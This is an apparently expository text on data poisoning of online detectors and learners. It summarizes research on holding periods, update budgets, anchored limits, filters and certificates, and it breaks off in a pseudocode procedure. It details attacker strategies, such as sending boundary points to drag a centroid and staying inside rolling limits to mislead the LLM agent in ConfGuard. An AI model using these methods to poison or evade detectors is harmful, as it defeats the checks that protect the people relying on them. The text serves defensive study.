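When readings drift steadily, a holding period makes the moving baseline lag further behind by a predictable amount. The baseline corrects 2% of the difference at each reading, so it trails a drift of d per reading by about d/0.02 = 50d. Holding each reading back for H readings adds another Hd. If the true level rises by 0.01 per reading, a holding period of 200 increases the lag from 0.5 to 2.5, which is close to the alarm margin of 3. With a holding period of 250, the average normal reading would reach the alarm limit.

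The benefit depends on when the attack began. In 2023, Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed measuring attacks by time instead of by the number of poisoned samples, since an attacker can often add more samples cheaply. They define two quantities:

- Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began: t_end − t_first + 1.
- Duration is how long the attack lasted: t_last − t_first + 1.

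Here t_first and t_last are the dates of the earliest and latest samples that the attacker inserted or removed. The attacker can change any number of samples but cannot choose false dates for them. A company can meet this condition by recording when each sample arrived instead of trusting dates supplied by users.

On these definitions, a holding period of H blocks every attack with an earliness of H or less, however many samples it contains, because none of the poison is old enough to train on. A short duration does not guarantee that an attack will be blocked, since even a one-day attack enters the training data when the holding period ends unless someone finds it first.

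Wang and Feizi did not test a holding period. Their defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new model in each period on data from the last n periods and takes a majority vote of the latest k models. An attack that began τ periods ago can affect at most the τ newest models. The older k − τ models give a certificate, meaning a proof that no such attack could have changed the answer, if

votes for the winning answer ≥ votes for any rival + τ,

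counting only the older models. The winner needs one more vote if the rule for breaking ties favours the rival.

For example, suppose 24 monthly models vote and the attack began at most 8 months ago. If 13 of the 16 older models vote "attack" and 3 vote "normal", the attacker cannot change the result, because "attack" would still win 13 to 11 even if all 8 newer models voted "normal".

Each model uses n periods of data, so an attack that lasted τ periods can affect up to τ + n − 1 consecutive models. With monthly periods, a six-month attack affects at most 6 models if n = 1, but up to 17 if n = 12. Training each model on more periods therefore weakens the certificate for duration, which must hold wherever the affected models fall in the sequence.

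Wang and Feizi calculated certificates on 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, with models that sorted headlines into 41 categories. With n = 1 and k = 24, they could guarantee the answers for a sizeable share of the test headlines against attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. These guarantees are close to the maximum, because even if all 24 models agree, an attacker who can change more than 12 of them can change the result.

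No single retention period suited both world news and travel headlines. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest 12 months of headlines instead of the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59.0% to 25.6% on world news but rose from 52.3% to 62.3% on travel.

Majority voting delays real changes in the same way as false ones. If only models trained after a new kind of attack appears can recognise it, 13 of the 24 monthly models must be replaced before a majority can detect it. The detector could therefore miss the attack for about a year, roughly as long as a poisoner would need to take control of the vote.

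## Limiting how much the detector may change

Persistence rules do not stop an attacker who moves the data slowly. An update budget limits the damage but does not distinguish real drift from poisoning, so both count against the budget.

### What a budget can limit

| Budget | What it bounds | How an attacker spends it |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one step | The effect of a single sample or batch | Sends many samples that each cause a full step |
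| Total change in a period | How fast the detector can move | Uses the full allowance in every period |
| Number of updates in a period | How often the detector learns | Packs each update with poison, or triggers pointless ones |
| One source's share of the data | How hard one source can pull against the rest | Acquires more sources |

The moving baseline already has a limit on upward steps. It ignores readings more than 3 above its current level, so no reading can raise it by more than 0.02 × 3 = 0.06. It has no limit on downward steps, which is why a single reading of −200 dropped it to −4. If the defender applied the same cap to downward steps, that reading would lower the baseline by only 0.06.

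The same cap weakens suppression. Without it, when the true level rose from 0 to 2, an attacker who controlled a tenth of the readings could hold the average baseline at 0 by sending −18 each time. Under the cap, each of those readings counts as only 3 below the baseline. The average baseline b then settles where 0.9 × (2 − b) = 0.1 × 3, at about 1.67, so it follows most of the real change.

A defender who caps total change must decide how to measure it. Adding up the size of every step would let noise use up the allowance. If clean readings vary around the baseline with a standard deviation of 1, the average step is about 0.016, and six or seven readings would exhaust a daily allowance of 0.1. Measuring how far the baseline has moved since the start of the day avoids this, because ordinary ups and downs mostly cancel.

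A cap on the number of updates doesn't limit how much a detector can change unless each update is also small. A detector that retrains only once a week could still change completely in that one update. An attacker can also use up the allowed updates so that the detector can't make one it needs. If two updates are allowed per day and the attacker triggers both in the morning, the detector cannot adapt to a real change in the afternoon.

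Suppose each source may supply at most a tenth of the readings used to update the baseline. By the formula 3f/(1 − f), an attacker who controls one source can raise the average baseline to at most 0.33. With three sources the limit is 1.29, and with five it is 3. The cap therefore works only if the defender can tell sources apart and new ones are hard to get. An attacker may find it difficult to take over a second sensor in a plant, but can usually open a second chatbot account easily.

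### Measuring from yesterday or from a verified state

An attacker who supplied every reading needed 50 steps to raise the baseline from 0 to 3, after which a reading of 6 passed without an alarm. If the baseline may rise by at most 0.1 a day, the same attack takes at least 30 days. The attacker needs only slightly more data, because two readings are enough to reach each day's limit. As with a dwell time, the delay helps only if someone uses it to look for the attack.

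This is a rolling limit, because each day's allowance starts from wherever the baseline ended the day before. If the attacker raised it by 0.1 yesterday, that higher level is today's starting point. With a daily cap c, the limit on total change after T days is

|b_T − b_0| ≤ cT,

which grows for as long as the attack continues.

An anchored limit measures from a verified state b_A instead:

|b_t − b_A| ≤ C at every time t.

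With C = 0.5 and an anchor at 0, the baseline cannot exceed 0.5, and any reading above 3.5 triggers an alert. An attacker cannot raise the baseline further until someone verifies the detector again and moves the anchor.

The protection then depends on how good that check is. If the reviewer accepts a poisoned baseline of 0.5 as the new anchor, the attacker can raise it to 1. After five such mistakes, the baseline can reach 3. A reviewer who only asks whether the detector has changed much since the last review will make this mistake every time, and the anchored limit will become a rolling one again. The reviewer needs evidence that the attacker could not have altered, such as a measurement from a separate, calibrated instrument.

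If the attacker controls less than one seventh of the readings, the anchored cap does not change the average baseline, because clean readings already keep that baseline below 0.5.

Both limits also restrict how the detector adapts to real changes. If the true level moves from 0 to 2, the baseline takes at least 20 days to follow under the daily cap. The anchored cap stops the baseline at 0.5, so ordinary readings only 1.5 above the new normal level trigger the alarm.

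Some learners limit change more softly, with a penalty that grows the further each update moves the model from its previous version. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) proves that for some problems no such penalty can guarantee that the model converges when frequent attacks shift the data.

For a neural network, the defender must also choose how to measure change. Limiting the change in its weights may not be enough, since in the accumulative attack on image classifiers, a single ordinary update ruined a model that had seemed to work normally. A defender could also limit how much the model's outputs change on a fixed set of verified samples.

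### How far an attacker can move a centroid detector

In 2010 Kloft and Laskov worked out the effect of such limits on a detector with any number of features. Their online centroid detector averages its training samples to find a centre c. It flags a sample x if

‖x − c‖ > r,

where r is a fixed radius. After accepting a sample, the simplest version of the detector moves its centre slightly towards it:

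c_new = c + (x − c)/n,

where n is the size of the training window. The moving baseline is a one-dimensional version with r = 3 and n = 1/0.02 = 50, except that its alarm is one-sided.

The attacker, who can only add samples, wants the detector to accept a malicious sample A that lies outside the radius. Let a be a vector of length 1 that points from the original centre c₀ towards A. Kloft and Laskov measure the attack's progress by the displacement

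D = (c − c₀) · a / r,

the distance the centre has moved in the attacker's direction, counted in radii.

The detector learns only from samples within r of the centre, so the attacker does best by sending c + ra, the point on the boundary in the direction of A. This moves the centre by r/n, and any other accepted sample moves it less in that direction. The attacker then repeats this from the new centre. For the moving baseline, this means always sending b + 3.

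If the attacker supplies every sample, the result depends on how the detector forgets. A detector that remembers everything gives each new sample less weight than the last. Starting from n clean samples, i attack samples produce a displacement of

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) samples, which grows exponentially with the distance D. But the detector also follows real drift more and more slowly. With a fixed-size window, every attack sample moves the centre by the same amount, so i attack samples give D = i/n.

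| Detector | Attack samples to move 1 radius (n = 50) | To move 3 radii |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers everything | At least 86 | At least 955 |
| Fixed window | 50 | 150 |

A detector that stores a fixed number of samples must remove one whenever it adds another. Removing a random sample gives the same average displacement as the simple formula, and removing the oldest is not much safer. Removing the stored sample most similar to the new one preserves variety, so it might seem safer.

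Kloft and Laskov tested that rule in simulations with 100 stored samples and between 2 and 100 features. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack samples, but it moved faster with more features, and with many features it moved faster than under the simple formula. Samples with many features lie far apart, so the attacker can place a new point farther from the stored sample it replaces while that sample is still its nearest neighbour.

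### The bound for a limited share of the stream

Now suppose each sample comes from the attacker with probability f, and clean samples average c₀. Kloft and Laskov first assume that the detector accepts every clean sample. An attack sample adds 1/n to the displacement, and a clean sample removes D/n on average. The expected displacement therefore follows

E[D_{i+1}] = E[D_i] + (1/n)(f − (1 − f)E[D_i])

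= (1 − (1 − f)/n) E[D_i] + f/n,

where i now counts all samples, clean ones included. Starting from D₀ = 0 and summing the geometric series gives

E[D_i] = [f/(1 − f)] × [1 − (1 − (1 − f)/n)^i].

The last bracket rises towards 1, so the expected displacement never exceeds f/(1 − f) radii, however long the attack lasts. With r = 3, this limit is 3f/(1 − f), the level at which the moving baseline settled. The window size n affects only how fast the expected displacement approaches the limit, but a larger window also reduces the random variation around the expected value.

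To move the centre by D radii, the attacker must supply more than a fraction D/(1 + D) of the stream. That is more than half of the stream for one radius and more than three quarters for three. Kloft and Laskov checked the formula in a simulation with f = 0.05 and a window of 100,000, and the centre followed the predicted curve closely over 500,000 samples.

A cap on each source's share therefore limits the total displacement without any anchor, which a rolling cap on change cannot do. But the limit holds only while clean samples keep arriving and average c₀. An attacker who keeps sending at night, when other users are quiet, has a larger share of the night's data unless the defender enforces the cap hour by hour.

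### How much web traffic the attacker needs

Kloft and Laskov tested the detector on web requests recorded over ten days at a German research institute. They drew 2,950 of the 145,069 recorded requests at random as normal data. They also generated 69 attack requests from 20 known exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run harmful code. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

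A real attacker can send only points in that space that correspond to valid requests. Kloft and Laskov built approximate attack points by joining pieces of normal requests. An attacker could place the result in a part of the request that web servers ignore. The method makes requests longer, which might attract attention.

When the attacker supplied all the new data, they had to overwrite between 2% and 35% of the 250 training samples to hide an exploit. The detector removed the most similar sample at each step, and the attack moved about half as fast as the simple formula predicts.

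When clean traffic was mixed in, the attacker needed to control a minimum share of the traffic to succeed. Kloft and Laskov calculated this share from each exploit's distance to the boundary and got values between 5.5% and 15.2%. These are far below one half because the exploits lay close to the boundary, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside it. On the moving baseline, a reading of 3.54 is 0.179 radii beyond the limit, and hiding it also takes a 15.2% share.

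They then simulated attacks on the easiest and hardest of these exploits. The attack on the hardest, which was predicted to need 15.2% of the traffic, failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%. The attack on the easiest succeeded at the predicted 5.5% and failed at a slightly lower share. Because the detector learned from the poisoned stream, these tests measure its update rule as well as its alarm.

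Kloft and Laskov suggest that generating 5.5% of a busy website's traffic would cost more than most attackers could earn. On a quiet site, 5.5% may be only a few requests an hour.

### Stopping updates when false alarms rise

The f/(1 − f) bound assumes that the detector learns from every clean sample. In practice, the detector starts to exclude some clean samples once its centre has moved, which speeds up the attack.

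To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov cap the false-alarm rate, the share of clean samples that the detector rejects. If it exceeds α, the defender restores a safe earlier state and temporarily stops updates. The cap leads to a slightly higher bound:

E[D] ≤ [f + α(1 − f)] / [(1 − f)(1 − α)].

Rejecting clean samples raises the bound for two reasons. Up to a share α of the clean samples no longer pull the centre back. These samples also tend to lie on the side away from the attack, so the average of the remaining clean samples shifts towards the attacker by at most α radii. With f = 0.1 and α = 0.005, the bound is 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 without rejections. The cap keeps the bound close to its original value but does not lower it. In Kloft and Laskov's simulations of the hardest exploit, which assumed a cap of 0.5%, the attacker with 16% of the traffic still succeeded.

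Kloft and Laskov explain that a very low cap α would keep updates switched off almost permanently, while a high one would let the attack through. They recommend 0.5% for their web traffic, five times the normal false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

A defender needs many samples to measure such a low rate. In the experiment, 0.5% of the 500 clean test requests was only two or three. Kloft and Laskov propose holding incoming data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, and training on it only after that check. The defender must still work out which alarms are false, a problem the experiment avoided by using requests already known to be clean.

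Real drift can also trigger the cap, because normal samples start to fall outside the old boundary. The defender would then restore the outdated state just when the detector needs to adapt. Kloft and Laskov count an attack as failed once it exceeds the cap. That assumption is right for an attacker who wants to hide an exploit, but an attacker who wants to suppress updates could exceed the cap on purpose.

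### Rejecting contradictory samples and blending two learners

In 2019 Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González, in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, proposed two defences for classifiers that learn online. One rejects samples that strongly contradict the current model, since these tend to have the largest effect on it. If f_y(x) is the probability that the model gives to the sample's stated label y, the model learns from the sample only if

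f_y(x) ≥ β.

Collinge and colleagues set β to 0.1 and used logistic regression, in which a sample changes the weights for its stated label in proportion to 1 − f_y(x). The rule therefore still admits samples that cause up to 90% of the largest possible step for their size, so it filters out implausible labels more than it limits step size.

The test used images of handwritten digits and an attacker who wanted the classifier to confuse 6 and 9. The attacker knew all the training data and adjusted each poisoned image to do as much damage as possible after the next update. Without the rejection rule, poisoning a tenth of the stream raised the error between the two digits from 12% to 25%. With the rule, the attack had no visible effect, and the rule did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

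This attacker did not try to get past the rule. Collinge and colleagues expect the rule to push attackers towards subtler and more persistent poisoning. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that several well-known defences fail when the poison closely resembles clean data. With enough poison, clean samples can have larger errors than poisoned ones, so rejecting the samples with the largest errors removes clean ones. Those tests were on models that predict numbers, not on online detectors.

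A high β would also keep the detector from adapting to real drift, because a new pattern contradicts the old model too. The digits did not drift, so the experiment could not measure this effect.

The other defence runs two classifiers with different learning rates and blends their answers:

f(x) = λ f_fast(x) + (1 − λ) f_slow(x).

The fast classifier follows drift, while the slow one changes little during a short attack. Collinge and colleagues gave the fast one a learning rate of 0.1 and the slow one 0.0001. After each batch of samples, the system adjusts λ to reduce the blended model's error on 200 verified clean images.

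The attacker now supplied 17% of the stream and tried to raise the overall error. Before the attack, λ was at its upper limit of 0.92, so the fast classifier dominated. During the attack, λ fell gradually to its lower limit of 0.08, which reduced the damage. It returned to 0.92 once the fast classifier had recovered. The blend protects the system's predictions but does not restrict updates, so both classifiers kept learning from the poisoned data throughout.

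The slow classifier has a small step budget, which protects it only against short attacks. A moving baseline with a learning rate a thousand times lower would take 50,000 readings instead of 50 to rise by 3. But if an attacker controlled a steady share f of the readings, it would eventually settle at the same level as the faster baseline.

Like any trusted test set, the clean images can go out of date. Testing on them could then favour the slow classifier just when the fast one is right. Collinge and colleagues mention testing on recent samples instead, but an attacker could poison those too. They describe their results as preliminary, and neither experiment used an anomaly detector.

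### An attacker who stays inside every step

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) measured how well a rolling limit holds against an attacker who knows the exact limit. ConfGuard protects a maintenance system in which a model uses sensor readings to predict how many operating cycles an engine has left, and a language-model agent then decides whether to order maintenance. ConfGuard checks each prediction before it reaches the agent and sends implausible ones to a person.

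The check relies on the fact that an engine's remaining life cannot rise and should fall by no more than one cycle per cycle. ConfGuard stores the last 30 predictions that it admitted and carries each one forward to the present. A prediction of 100 made five cycles ago, for example, becomes 95 now. The reference is the median:

R = median of (p_i − j_i),

where p_i is a prediction admitted j_i cycles ago. ConfGuard admits a new prediction if it lies within a set tolerance of the reference, with some allowance for new engines, whose predictions stay at the model's maximum of 125. It then adds the new prediction to the history. The prediction model itself stays fixed, so this tests a limit on what may enter a detector's reference history and not a limit on retraining.

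The attacker can alter the sensor readings slightly and wants the system to order maintenance on a healthy engine. In tests on 100 simulated aircraft engines, an attacker with a single attempt against a clean history could do this in 4.6% of healthy windows. With a static limit, which checks only that predictions stay within a fixed physical range, the attacker could do it in 52.9%.

A persistent attacker, who planned each window afresh and always stayed inside the admitted range, did much better. This attacker succeeded in 63.8% of healthy windows, compared with 100% under the static limit. ConfGuard did not raise an alarm against this attacker before the first harmful decision on any engine, but it raised one in time on every engine when attackers ignored the limit.

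The persistent attack works because every admitted prediction becomes part of the reference. The attacker lowers the prediction as far as the tolerance allows, which lowers the median, so the next window starts from a lower level. Arunkumar and colleagues calculate that reaching a false maintenance order takes at least 3.4 windows, so the limit delays this attacker by only a few steps. The test assumes that the attacker can produce any prediction within reach of the altered readings, so 63.8% is an upper estimate.

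A longer history is harder for an attacker to shift. The attacker's success rate was 86.8% with 5 stored predictions and 84.8% with 10. Tightening the tolerance also helps, but the tighter it is, the more false alarms it causes. The table shows the results for a history of 5.

| Tolerance for a fall in the prediction | Clean windows sent to a person | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|
| 18.2 cycles | 3.0% | 86.8% |
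| 15.2 cycles | 6.4% | 84.0% |
| 10.8 cycles | 16.5% | 77.5% |

The tightest setting sends a person more than five times as many clean windows as the loosest does, but the attacker still succeeds more than three quarters of the time.

An attacker can also exploit the limit itself. One attack deliberately pushed predictions outside the admitted range, which made ConfGuard refer 96.1% of decisions to a person and nearly stopped the automated system. Arunkumar and colleagues suggest limiting how many referrals each engine can cause, but they did not test this.

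One proposed defence against the slow drift is an anchor that the attacker cannot change, such as the engine's condition at the last human inspection. In tests, a partial version that updated the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles cut the persistent attacker's success from 63.8% with a rolling reference to 48.0%. ConfGuard still sent only 2.7% of clean windows to a person. With an inspection every 50 cycles, the attacker's success rose to 65.5%, slightly higher than with the rolling reference, because the old reference no longer matched the ageing engine and the range of admissible predictions had widened again.

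Arunkumar and colleagues also suggest treating a long run of steps in the same direction as a warning sign, but they report no separate results for it. They also did not test what they consider the full fix, a reference that the attacker cannot influence at all.

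## Which attacks can be defended against in theory

A proof can cover every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has thought of, whereas a test covers only the attacks that researchers tried. However, the learners in such proofs are usually much simpler than a working detector. The proofs below concern filters on the training data, attackers who react to each update, and penalties on change. None of them covers a dwell time or a hard cap on total change, so any conclusions about those rules are inferred, not proved.

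### When a filter makes poisoning fast, slow or impossible

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, analysed a classifier that learns by online gradient descent. It has weights θ and receives samples x with labels y of +1 or −1. After each sample, logistic regression changes the weights to

θ_new = θ + ηyx / (1 + exp(y θ·x)),

where η is the learning rate. A filter discards any sample outside an allowed set. The attacker knows the filter and the whole clean stream, can insert up to K samples anywhere, and wants the final weights to equal a chosen target θ*.

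A sample x labelled −1 has the same effect as −x labelled +1, so the proof can treat every label as +1. Each accepted sample then moves the weights by a positive multiple of x. To reach the target, positive multiples of allowed samples must add up to the vector from the starting weights to θ*. There are three cases:

- **Fast:** The allowed set includes arbitrarily short vectors in the required direction. The attacker can then remove at least a fixed fraction of the remaining distance with each sample. If each sample removes a tenth, 44 samples remove 99% of the distance.
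- **Impossible:** The allowed set fits inside a convex region that contains no point in the required direction. A region is convex if it contains every weighted average of its points, so no combination of allowed samples can point towards the target, however large K is.
- **Anything from fast to impossible:** The allowed set includes points in the required direction but not the shortest ones.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the last case with a single weight that starts at 0.5, a target of 1 and a learning rate of 1. One sample of size 1.63 moves the weight to the target. If the filter allows only samples of size 10, the attacker needs at least 8 of them, and if it allows only size 20, at least 551. Each larger sample moves the weight less because the classifier already labels it with confidence. If the filter allows only samples of size 2.5, the first moves the weight past the target to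 about 1.06, and any more move it further away.

That last attack counts as impossible, although it ends within 0.06 of the target. The general impossibility result likewise rules out only one exact target, so the attacker might still reach a nearby target, or a different one that does as much harm.

### What the filters do in practice

A filter that only caps the length of x always leaves poisoning in the fast case, because it allows short vectors in every direction. No sample can move the weights by more than η times the cap, so this filter is a budget on step size, and it too only delays the attack. A lower cap lengthens the delay but also discards more clean samples.

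The Slab filter works better. The defender calculates the average of each class, μ₊ and μ₋, from clean data that the attacker cannot alter. The filter rejects a sample if

|(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| > τ.

One defense rejects any sample that lies more than a threshold τ from its class average, measured along the line between the two class averages. If τ is small enough and the averages lie on opposite sides of the origin, every accepted sample pushes the weights the same way along that line, so no number of accepted samples can reverse the classifier in that direction.

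Wang and colleagues tested the filters on tumour measurements, film reviews and two sets of images. The attacker added 80 to 200 poisoned samples after the clean stream and tried to reverse the classifier. The Slab filter could block the attack while accepting 70% to 80% of clean samples. The length cap was the weakest filter. The boundaries between the cases matched the theory only roughly, partly because some attacks classed as fast in the theory still needed more samples than the attacker had.

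In a more realistic test, the attacker supplied a tenth of the stream at random positions, knew only the earlier samples, and tried to cause errors throughout the stream. The Slab filter again did best. Most filters worked best when they accepted 70% or 90% of clean samples, because stricter settings discarded too much of the data the classifier needed to learn from.

Poisoning caused the most errors on the film reviews and the fewest on the tumour measurements. Two proofs help explain why the number of errors depends on the task. Both assume one poisoned sample for every ten clean ones and a filter that caps length. The attacker can cause errors on at most 10% of clean samples when the task has a single feature, but almost certainly on at least half of the first million when it has 10,000 features.

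In the larger task, each clean sample gives the classifier information about one feature, while a poisoned sample can change 1,000 weights at once. One such poisoned sample lowers the sum of the weights by at least 15.8, and ten clean samples raise it by at most 5.2. A cap on each source's share may therefore protect a complex detector much less well than a simple one. Kloft and Laskov's displacement bound does not depend on the number of features, but it applies to a centroid, where each clean sample affects every feature.

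The data did not drift in these experiments. The Slab filter's class averages stay fixed, so the filter would probably start to reject clean samples if the data moved away from those averages.

### Bounding the harm from an attacker who reacts

In Bose and colleagues' model, the dynamic attacker reacts to every update. Each sample comes from the attacker with probability f, and the attacker may give it any value z from a fixed allowed set. The attacker tries to maximise the long-run average of some harm L(θ), such as the classifier's error.

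The learner's next state depends only on its current state and the next sample, so the attacker faces a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices whose results are partly random. Finding the best attack exactly is usually too hard. Bose and colleagues instead compute a certificate, an upper limit on the harm from any attack. They choose a function V of the learner's state and use the fact that

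average harm ≤ the maximum over θ and z of { L(θ) + E[V(θ_next)] − V(θ) }.

The last two terms are the expected change in V over one step. Once the learner reaches a stable long-run pattern, these changes average zero, so adding them leaves the average harm unchanged. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the inequality holds. Any choice of V gives a valid limit, and the defender looks for the V that gives the lowest limit.

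The same argument works for the moving baseline. Let the harm be b, and let the attacker send any reading up to b + 3. The expected step is then at most h[3f − (1 − f)b]. With V(b) = b/[h(1 − f)], the expected change in V is at most 3f/(1 − f) − b. Adding the harm b leaves

3f/(1 − f),

the level at which the baseline settled when the attacker always sent b + 3. No reactive strategy can achieve a higher long-run average, provided the detector still accepts every clean reading and those readings average 0.

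For learners with more features, Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions for V, which lets them compute certificates with standard optimisation methods. They compute certificates for a learner that estimates an average and for linear classifiers. The classifier calculation simplifies some constraints, so its certificate may overstate the possible harm.

### Using certificates to choose a learning rule

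A defender can compute a certificate for each candidate learning rule and choose the rule that minimises

harm without an attack + κ × certificate,

averaged over several example data sets. A larger κ gives more weight to security. To choose settings for a classifier that separates handwritten 1s from 7s, Bose and colleagues used other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9. They compared five learning rates and five strengths of regularisation, here a penalty that keeps the weights small.

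Both the certificates and the attacks showed that some settings left the classifier much more vulnerable than others. The three attacks tested always caused less harm than the certificate allowed. This is consistent with the proof, but it does not show how close the certificate is to the harm the best possible attack could cause.

Bose and colleagues also added random noise to each update of the estimated average, and report lower error under attack than without noise. But noise cannot improve the worst case for this learner. Because the update is linear and the noise averages zero, an attacker could ignore the noise and still cause the same shift on average, while the noise would add its own error. The noise may have helped only against the particular attacker they tested.

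The tested problems were small. The learner that estimated averages worked in 20 dimensions. The image classifiers used features from an existing neural network, reduced to the 30 directions in which the features varied most. Only a linear classifier was trained on these, with 1% to 5% of its data poisoned. A similar test used text features to predict how helpful a chatbot's answers were.

The certificates depend on two budgets, f for the attacker's share of samples and the allowed set for what each sample can be. Because f is the same at every step, the certificates do not cover an attacker who saves up samples for a burst, whereas the temporal certificates of Wang and Feizi do. A dwell time could in principle fit the same framework if the learner's state included the count of consecutive windows, but Bose and colleagues did not attempt that calculation, which would be larger.

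### Why a steady push defeats a penalty on change

Hu and Duan study continual learning, in which a model trains on a series of data sets called tasks. After task t, the new weights w_t minimise

error on task t + ½‖w − w_{t−1}‖²_H,

where the matrix H sets the penalty on change, which acts as a soft update budget. Hu and Duan treat its choice as a zero-sum game, in which the defender sets H to reduce the model's error and the attacker poisons tasks to increase it. They ask whether the error falls to zero as the number of tasks T grows.

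Whether an attack can be defended against in theory depends on three of its properties. The first is frequency: a frequent attack poisons a fixed share of the tasks, while a rare one poisons a fixed number, however long learning continues. The second is the budget per task, which grows at least in proportion to T in an unlimited attack and more slowly in a bounded one. The third is whether the poison pushes the data in some direction on average or averages zero.

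| Frequency | Budget per attack | Average push | Can a defence guarantee convergence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Not zero | No |
| Frequent | Unlimited | Zero or not | No |
| Rare | Unlimited | Zero or not | Yes |
| Frequent | Bounded | Zero | Yes |

To prove the first row, Hu and Duan use a model with a single weight. Each task supplies one reading, equal to the true value w* plus noise that averages zero. The attacker adds the same amount Δ to every reading. The update is then a weighted average,

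w_t = c_t w_{t−1} + (1 − c_t)(reading + Δ),

with c_t between 0 and 1. A stronger penalty brings c_t closer to 1. Let m_t be the average error, E[w_t − w*]. Then

m_t = c_t m_{t−1} + (1 − c_t)Δ, so m_t − Δ = c_t(m_{t−1} − Δ).

Applying this to every task gives

m_T = Δ + (c₁c₂…c_T)(m₀ − Δ).

Without an attack, Δ = 0 and the error is (c₁c₂…c_T)m₀. To remove a mistake in the starting weight, the defender must let the product c₁c₂…c_T shrink to zero, but then the average error under attack approaches Δ. If the defender keeps the product from shrinking to zero, the starting mistake never disappears, even without an attack.

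For example, suppose the weight starts 2 too high and Δ = 0.5. With c = 0.98, which matches the moving baseline, the average error after 200 tasks is 0.04 without the attack and 0.53 with it. If the defender increases the penalty over time so that c_t = 1 − 1/(t + 1)², the product of the c_t values never falls below one half. The average error settles at 1 without the attack and 1.25 with it.

This algebra assumes the defender sets the penalties without looking at the data, but a simpler argument also covers other learners. A poisoned stream with true value w* looks exactly like a clean stream with true value w* + Δ. A learner that receives only this stream must treat both cases the same way, so it can't be right in both.

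The harm can be limited even without convergence. In this example, the average error approaches Δ, which may be small compared with the alarm margin. The attacker here poisons every task. If the attacker poisoned only a random share f of them, the same algebra would give an error of fΔ.

By this argument, neither a dwell time nor a rolling budget seems able to stop a steady push on its own. An anchored budget seems able to, but only by also blocking equally large real changes. Corroboration can help if the attacker has left the evidence in at least one channel unaltered, because the poisoned and clean cases then look different.

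The second row of the table includes attacks whose pushes average to zero. Averaging over T tasks can divide the variance of random noise by at most T, so if the attacker's noise variance grows in proportion to T, the error never reaches zero.

### Comparing consecutive updates to catch rare attacks

When attacks are rare, the defender can try to find and discard the poisoned updates. A large update is not enough evidence of poisoning, because a clean task also causes a large update when it corrects earlier poison. Hu and Duan therefore combine the two latest updates in a way that cancels the effect of all earlier tasks.

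With a single weight and a constant c, the combination is

(w_t − w_{t−1}) − c(w_{t−1} − w_{t−2}) = (1 − c)(r_t − r_{t−1}),

where r_t is the reading from task t, including any poison. The score is the size of this difference, so it compares only the latest two readings. With more features, the method uses matrices to make the same kind of comparison along directions that the two tasks share. If the score is too high, the defender cannot tell which of the two tasks contained poison, so the method discards both updates and restores the model from before them.

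Hu and Duan prove that with a suitable threshold, the final squared error is at most of order K²/(εT), where K of the T tasks are poisoned and ε is the maximum probability of any false alarm. An undetected attack can have a squared size of order T/ε, because the threshold must be high enough to limit false alarms over all T tasks. Each task has a weight of about 1/T in the final model, so the attack's squared effect is of order 1/(εT). If K such attacks all shift the model in the same direction, the squared effect is K² times as large.

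If K is fixed, this limit falls tenfold when the number of tasks grows tenfold. If the attacker poisons a tenth of all tasks, K²/T equals T/100, which grows with T, so the guarantee becomes useless. Capping a source's share therefore does not make its attacks rare in this sense, but capping the total number of updates it can ever influence would.

The proof covers linear regression in which the true weights never change and the attacker changes only the labels. In tests on two sets of images, each split into 100 tasks, Hu and Duan poisoned ten randomly chosen tasks. They flagged scores well above the recent average instead of using the threshold from the proof. The method detected every attack on both sets, and on one, the model's accuracy barely changed during the attacks.

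In the single-weight formula, a push that is the same in two consecutive readings cancels out of the score, so the score can reveal a steady push when it starts or stops, but not while it continues. Gradual poisoning may never raise the score much, because it changes the readings so little from one task to the next. A sudden real change raises the score just as a false one does.

After restoring an old model, the algorithm accepts the next task unchecked, because it no longer has two earlier models to compare. In the single-weight case, it would reject the first task that showed a lasting change and accept the next, whether the change was real or false. The method would then behave much like a persistence rule with a very short dwell time.

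### Reducing the effect of frequent noise

Discarding poisoned tasks does not work if the attacker poisons nearly all of them. But if the poison is bounded and averages to zero, the model can still converge, because the poison cancels out over many tasks. Hu and Duan's defence for this case speeds up convergence.

An attacker with a limited amount of noise does the most damage by putting all of it into the direction where the model is most sensitive. Under a standard penalty, the harm can depend on a single direction about which the data contain little information. The defender responds by increasing the penalty on change in the most sensitive directions until several of them are equally sensitive, so that the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another.

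With either penalty, the upper bound on the error falls in proportion to 1/T, but Hu and Duan prove a smaller bound for theirs in a special case where the protected directions stay the same. In a test on images, their penalty also kept accuracy higher under frequent attacks than two standard methods did. One of those methods, which mixes stored samples from earlier tasks into its training, kept accuracy higher than the standard penalty when attacks were rare, because the stored samples were clean, but lower when attacks were frequent.

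A small step budget should also reduce this kind of noise, since it makes the detector average over more data. At the moving baseline's learning rate of 0.02, independent noise in the readings adds only about 1% of its variance to the baseline. Some noise always remains because the learning rate is fixed. Removing it would require steps that keep shrinking, like those of the centroid detector that averages over all past data.

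## Combining the defences, and what they cost when the world really changes

The three defences together can cover some of each other's gaps. But each one delays learning when a change is real and gives an attacker another way to prevent a needed update.

### One update procedure

The procedure below protects a moving baseline b for the water level in a tank. The level sensor sends one reading a minute, with a standard deviation of 1 around the true level. Three channels provide evidence of a change: that sensor, a second level sensor, and flow meters on the pipes. The trusted data are a technician's readings from a portable gauge.

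```
b = 0, anchor = 0, target = none

every hour:
    raise an alarm for each reading above b + 3
    store the hour's readings with their arrival times
    if target is none:
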